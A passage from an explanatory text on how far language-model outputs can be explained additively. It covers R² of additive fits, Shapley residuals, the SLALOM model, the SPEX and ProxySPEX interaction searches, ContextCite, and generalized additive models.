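The middle row counts twice, once for each feature. For AND, every error is 1/4 in size, so the four squared errors sum to 1/4. The squared differences between the outputs and their average sum to 3/4, so R² is 1 − (1/4)/(3/4) = 2/3. R² is also 2/3 for OR. For XOR, the best weights are both zero, so R² is 0.

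An AND of more features is further from additive. R² is 3/7 for three features. For ten, it is about 0.01, because only one of the 1,024 masks gives an output of 1. The weights of the best fit are the Banzhaf values, which equal the Shapley values when there are two features but usually differ when there are more.

R² gives equal weight to every mask. Nearly all masks of a 100-word text hide between 35 and 65 words, so we can infer little from a low R² about the effect of deleting one or two.

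Whether effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose an answer starts at even odds, and two independent pieces of evidence each multiply its odds by 9. The first piece raises the probability from 50% to 90% and the second raises it to 98.8%, so the contributions are 40 and 8.8 percentage points. In log odds, each piece adds 2.2. Researchers who fit additive models to classifiers therefore often use log odds.

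### What a Shapley value leaves out

R² describes the value function as a whole. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for each feature, based on a geometric interpretation of the Shapley value.

Take feature 1 in the AND model, and try to build a new value function that contains only its effect. The new function should change by feature 1's marginal contribution when feature 1 joins a set, and stay the same when feature 2 joins. If feature 1 joins first, the total change is 0. If it joins second, the total change is 1. Both routes end at the same set, so no function can meet both requirements. The function with the smallest squared errors changes by 1/2 along either route, which is feature 1's Shapley value. The residuals are the errors that remain:

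| Step | Required change | Change in the closest function | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 joins the empty set | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Feature 2 then joins | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Feature 2 joins the empty set | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Feature 1 then joins | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

A feature's residuals are all zero if and only if it makes the same contribution to every set. In XOR, where both Shapley values are 0, the residuals are 1/2 or −1/2, twice the size of those in AND. A feature that never contributes also has a Shapley value of 0, but its residuals are all 0, so the residuals distinguish it from a feature in XOR. The residuals in OR are the same size as those in AND but have the opposite signs.

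*Shapley Residuals* proposes using the residuals as a warning against reading too much into Shapley scores. Calculating the residuals exactly is practical only for inputs with few features, since even 20 features involve about 10 million steps in which one feature is added to a set of others.

### Why a transformer has trouble adding

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a simplified transformer cannot represent an additive model of its tokens, except in trivial cases.

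The attention mechanism prevents a transformer from behaving like an additive model, in which each word adds a fixed amount to the output. Attention turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and takes a weighted average of the vectors, using a function called softmax to make the weights positive and sum to 1. An additive model of film reviews might add 1.5 to its output for each "perfect", so its output would rise every time the word was repeated. But if a review contains only the word "perfect", a transformer's output stays the same however often the word is repeated, because the average of identical vectors is the same as any one of them.

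Adding layers does not help, because each layer passes identical vectors to the next. The proof also covers additive models in which a token's weight depends on its position. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof assumes that the transformer has no positional embeddings, which real models use to represent each token's position. With these embeddings, ten copies of a word no longer have identical vectors, but Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size still could not undo the averaging for every possible sequence. The proof also assumes that the text contains only copies of one token. BERT usually receives a special marker at the start of the text, and the marker's share of the average shrinks as more copies of "perfect" are added, so the output can change.

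A more important limit for explanations is that the proof compares texts of different lengths, whereas many attribution methods keep the length fixed by replacing words with a placeholder. A transformer that attends equally to all tokens and then applies a linear formula is exactly additive for texts of a given length. How accurate an additive explanation can be therefore depends on the trained model, and the theorem doesn't support the paper's claim that such explanations of transformers cannot be accurate.

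Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with their positional embeddings in place, on texts generated from a ten-word vocabulary and labelled by an additive rule. When they repeated "perfect" several times, the correct output rose with each repetition. Simple fully connected networks came close to this, while the transformers' output stayed almost constant. SHAP gave each "perfect" too high a score in short texts and too low a score in long ones. Texts of this kind almost never occurred in training, so the experiment is better evidence of how the models extrapolate than of how they treat normal sentences.

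### Two scores for each word

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, short for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token a value v and an importance s, and approximates the transformer's log odds by a weighted average:

output = sum of exp(s(i)) × v(i) / sum of exp(s(i))

A token's value is the output when that token is the only input, and its importance s determines its weight, exp(s), when the model averages the values of several tokens. Suppose "good" has a value of 2 and a weight of 3, while "the" has a value of 1 and a weight of 1. The output for the two together is (3 × 2 + 1 × 1)/4 = 1.75, whereas an additive model would give 2 + 1 = 3. Deleting "the" raises the output from 1.75 to 2, even though the value of "the" is positive.

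A transformer can represent any model of this form. Queries with one or two tokens are enough to recover the values and importances, but that procedure is numerically unstable, so the researchers instead fit the formula to thousands of outputs.

They deleted up to ten tokens from texts and tested how well each method predicted the change in output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's, though the version that achieved this was fitted to the same kind of deletion that the test used. SLALOM did no better than SHAP at ranking the tokens, so its advantage is in predicting the size of a change.

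For readers who want one number per token, the paper multiplies v by exp(s) and describes the result as proportional to the gradient of the output. That gradient is actually proportional to exp(s) × (v − output). For "the" in the example, the gradient is negative but v × exp(s) is positive, so the combined score allows the misreading that the two separate scores prevent.

SLALOM also can't describe every interaction. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so if "never" and "fails" are each negative on their own, the formula can't give "never fails" a positive score.

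### How far language models depart from additivity

The double negative "Her acting never fails to impress" comes from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025). Masking "never" changes the sentence's classification from positive to negative. Methods that give each word a single score assign positive scores to "never" and "fails", but these scores don't show that the words work as a pair.

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) searches for such interactions. It writes the value function as a sum of parity terms, one for each set of features. Each term is a coefficient multiplied by 1 if the number of masked features in its set is even, or by −1 if it is odd. The best additive fit uses only the terms for single features. A term for two features behaves like an XOR.

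A 100-word input has far too many sets of words to test each one. But masking or unmasking a word reverses the sign of exactly the terms that include it, so the pattern of reversals shows which words belong to a large term. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, to choose its masks and decode the patterns. This works only if a few terms are much larger than the rest.

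Kang and colleagues tested DistilBERT on film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on two kinds of question answering. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding. For each input, the researchers measured R² on 10,000 random masks:

| Task | Features per input | Additive fit | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
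| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The additive fit is about as good on the reviews as it is for a single AND. On the questions, it explains half of the variance or less in most groups. For the shortest HotpotQA inputs, R² rises from 0.38 to 0.63 when the fit includes pairs of sentences, to 0.77 with sets of three and to 0.84 with sets of four, as expected if the answer depends on several facts at once.

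SHAP values did much worse as an additive fit, with an R² below zero in most groups. Kang and colleagues do not find this surprising, because Shapley values are designed to sum to the model's output on the complete input, not to predict its outputs on masked inputs.

One case study gave GPT-4o mini, a closed model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that this combination triggered an answer suited to the original problem. Their explanation is plausible, but a single prompt provides little evidence for it.

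### Few interactions, and nested ones

SPEX used on average about 80 terms for reviews of more than 1,000 words, and between 36 and 108 for the groups of questions. These are tiny fractions of the possible interactions, but the terms for the longest reviews explain only 71% of the variance. The rest could come from many small interactions that the search missed. DistilBERT also normally accepts at most 512 tokens, so it may not have processed many of the words in those reviews.

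In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report that the large interactions are usually nested. If the term for a set of three words is large, the terms for the pairs inside it tend to be large too. To measure this, they took the largest terms for an input, removed one feature at a time from each set, and checked how often the smaller set's term was also among the largest. The rate was above 80% for 20 film reviews and for 20 images with captions.

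The nesting finding does not show that the words in a large interaction also have effects of their own, because nesting here is a property of the coefficients of parity terms. Suppose an output is 1 only if three particular words are all present. No single word or pair has any effect alone, but the function's parity terms for each word, each pair and all three words together have coefficients of the same size, so it would count as perfectly nested.

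Nesting makes it possible to find interactions with fewer runs of the model. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on random masks, because such trees build larger interactions out of smaller ones, and then extracts the parity terms from the trees. It needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for an equally good fit, and about 200 terms were enough. SPEX needs roughly 20,000 runs for an input with 100 features.

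Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with additive models on film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images, using DistilBERT, small Llama models and the image-and-text model CLIP. ProxySPEX's fit was about 15% to 25% better on average. The additive models' fit stopped improving as the number of masks grew, which suggests that it was limited by their additive form rather than by a shortage of data. Simulations showed that the trees ProxySPEX uses do poorly when interactions are few but not nested.

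### Do different models share the same interactions?

Two papers from 2026 use AND interactions instead of parity terms. An AND interaction counts only if every word in a set is present, and is the same thing as a unanimity game in the proof of Shapley's theorem. A sum of AND interactions can reproduce any value function, so an exact match is no evidence about how a model works. Experiments need to test whether a short list of interactions is enough.

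*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions and also used OR interactions, which count if at least one word in the set is present. The largest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced the models' outputs on all masks. For a question with 13 words, 3% is still about 490 interactions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 50 to 150 interactions per prompt.

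Both papers rely on a 2024 theorem by Qihan Ren and colleagues, which limits the number of large interactions under three conditions. The model must have no interactions among more than a certain number of parts of the input, its average confidence must rise as more of the input is revealed, and its confidence must not fall too sharply when parts are masked. A model that tests whether the number of words is odd violates these conditions and needs an interaction for every set of words. The second condition applies to the average over masks, so it allows some of the individual falls in confidence described in the previous section.

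Lou and colleagues compared pairs of open models, including several Qwen and Llama models, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. They counted an interaction as shared if both models had it with the same sign. In one prompt, the words "strong" and "spatial" together raised the score for "variation" as the next word. Shared interactions usually involved fewer words, and more advanced models tended to share more of them. The unshared interactions largely cancelled one another out.

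Lou and colleagues regard the cancelling interactions as similar to noise. This goes further than the evidence, because two effects that cancel in the complete prompt may no longer cancel when one word is removed. Predicting what a removal would do therefore requires knowing both effects.

A short list of interactions can also change when the prompt is edited trivially. Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models with edits such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the large interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Interactions among many words were the least stable. A list that closely matches a model's behaviour may therefore do so for only one exact wording of the prompt.

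### When an additive model is enough

*ContextCite* (2024) uses an additive model to find which parts of a supplied text a language model relied on for a statement. It repeatedly removes a random selection of sentences and records how likely the model is to produce the statement without them. Then, as *AttriBoT* (2024) describes, it fits a lasso regression to the results and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same approach with log odds rather than probabilities. Lasso sets most coefficients to zero, so if only a few sentences matter, it can learn from fewer runs than there are sentences.

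The tests in ContextCite used Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from a collection of news articles and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of questions with supporting text. The paper reports that a small number of runs was enough for an accurate fit.

This is compatible with the poor additive fits on HotpotQA. If one sentence contains the answer, only that sentence has much effect, and there is little for it to interact with. If the answer needs one fact from each of two sentences, the model behaves more like an AND. If either of two sentences states the whole answer, the model behaves like an OR, and an additive model will overestimate what the second sentence adds. A user can check this by removing the sentences separately and together.

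None of these papers measured additivity in a current frontier system. The language models named above have at most 14 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o mini on the trolley prompt and GPT-4o in a brief demonstration of SLALOM. Larger models might use more interactions because they solve harder problems, or their interactions might be more stable, as Qin and colleagues found when comparing open models of different sizes.

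### Models that are additive by design

Instead of testing whether a model is additive, a designer can build one that must be. In a generalized additive model, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, each feature has its own function:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The functions can be curved, so the effect of income may level off or reverse. In a neural additive model, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2020, each function is a small neural network that takes only one feature as input.

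A reader can draw each function as a graph, and together the graphs show the complete model. If income rises from a to b, the output changes by f₁(b) − f₁(a), whatever the applicant's other features are. The effects of several changes add up, as the participants in the credit interviews assumed. With independent sampling, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its graph at the applicant's value minus the graph's average height.

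If the output is in log odds, these guarantees apply to the log odds and not to the probability.

An additive model can't represent interactions between features. How much accuracy it loses as a result depends on the task. If the correct answer is the XOR of two features and all four combinations are equally common, an additive model can do no better than guess. It loses nothing on AND and OR if only the final decision matters, because a threshold on x₁ + x₂ gives the right answer for both. Agarwal and colleagues found that their models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees on tables of data, and about as accurate as other generalized additive models. The loss is likely to be greater for text, because an additive model of words has to give "never" the same weight in "never fails" and "never works". Some versions add functions for a few chosen pairs of features,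 which readers can still view as heat maps.

Correlated features remain a problem because, as with other models, equally good versions can give the same feature different effects. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the models x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ make the same predictions, but the graph for x₂ rises in the first and falls in the second. Statisticians call this ambiguity concurvity when the functions can be curved.

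Correlation can also hide an interaction. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, x₁x₂ equals x₁², so an additive model can fit the product perfectly using x₁ alone. The two formulas give different results only when the features take different values. At (2, 2), both give 4, but if x₂ alone rises to 5, the product becomes 10 and the additive model still predicts 4.
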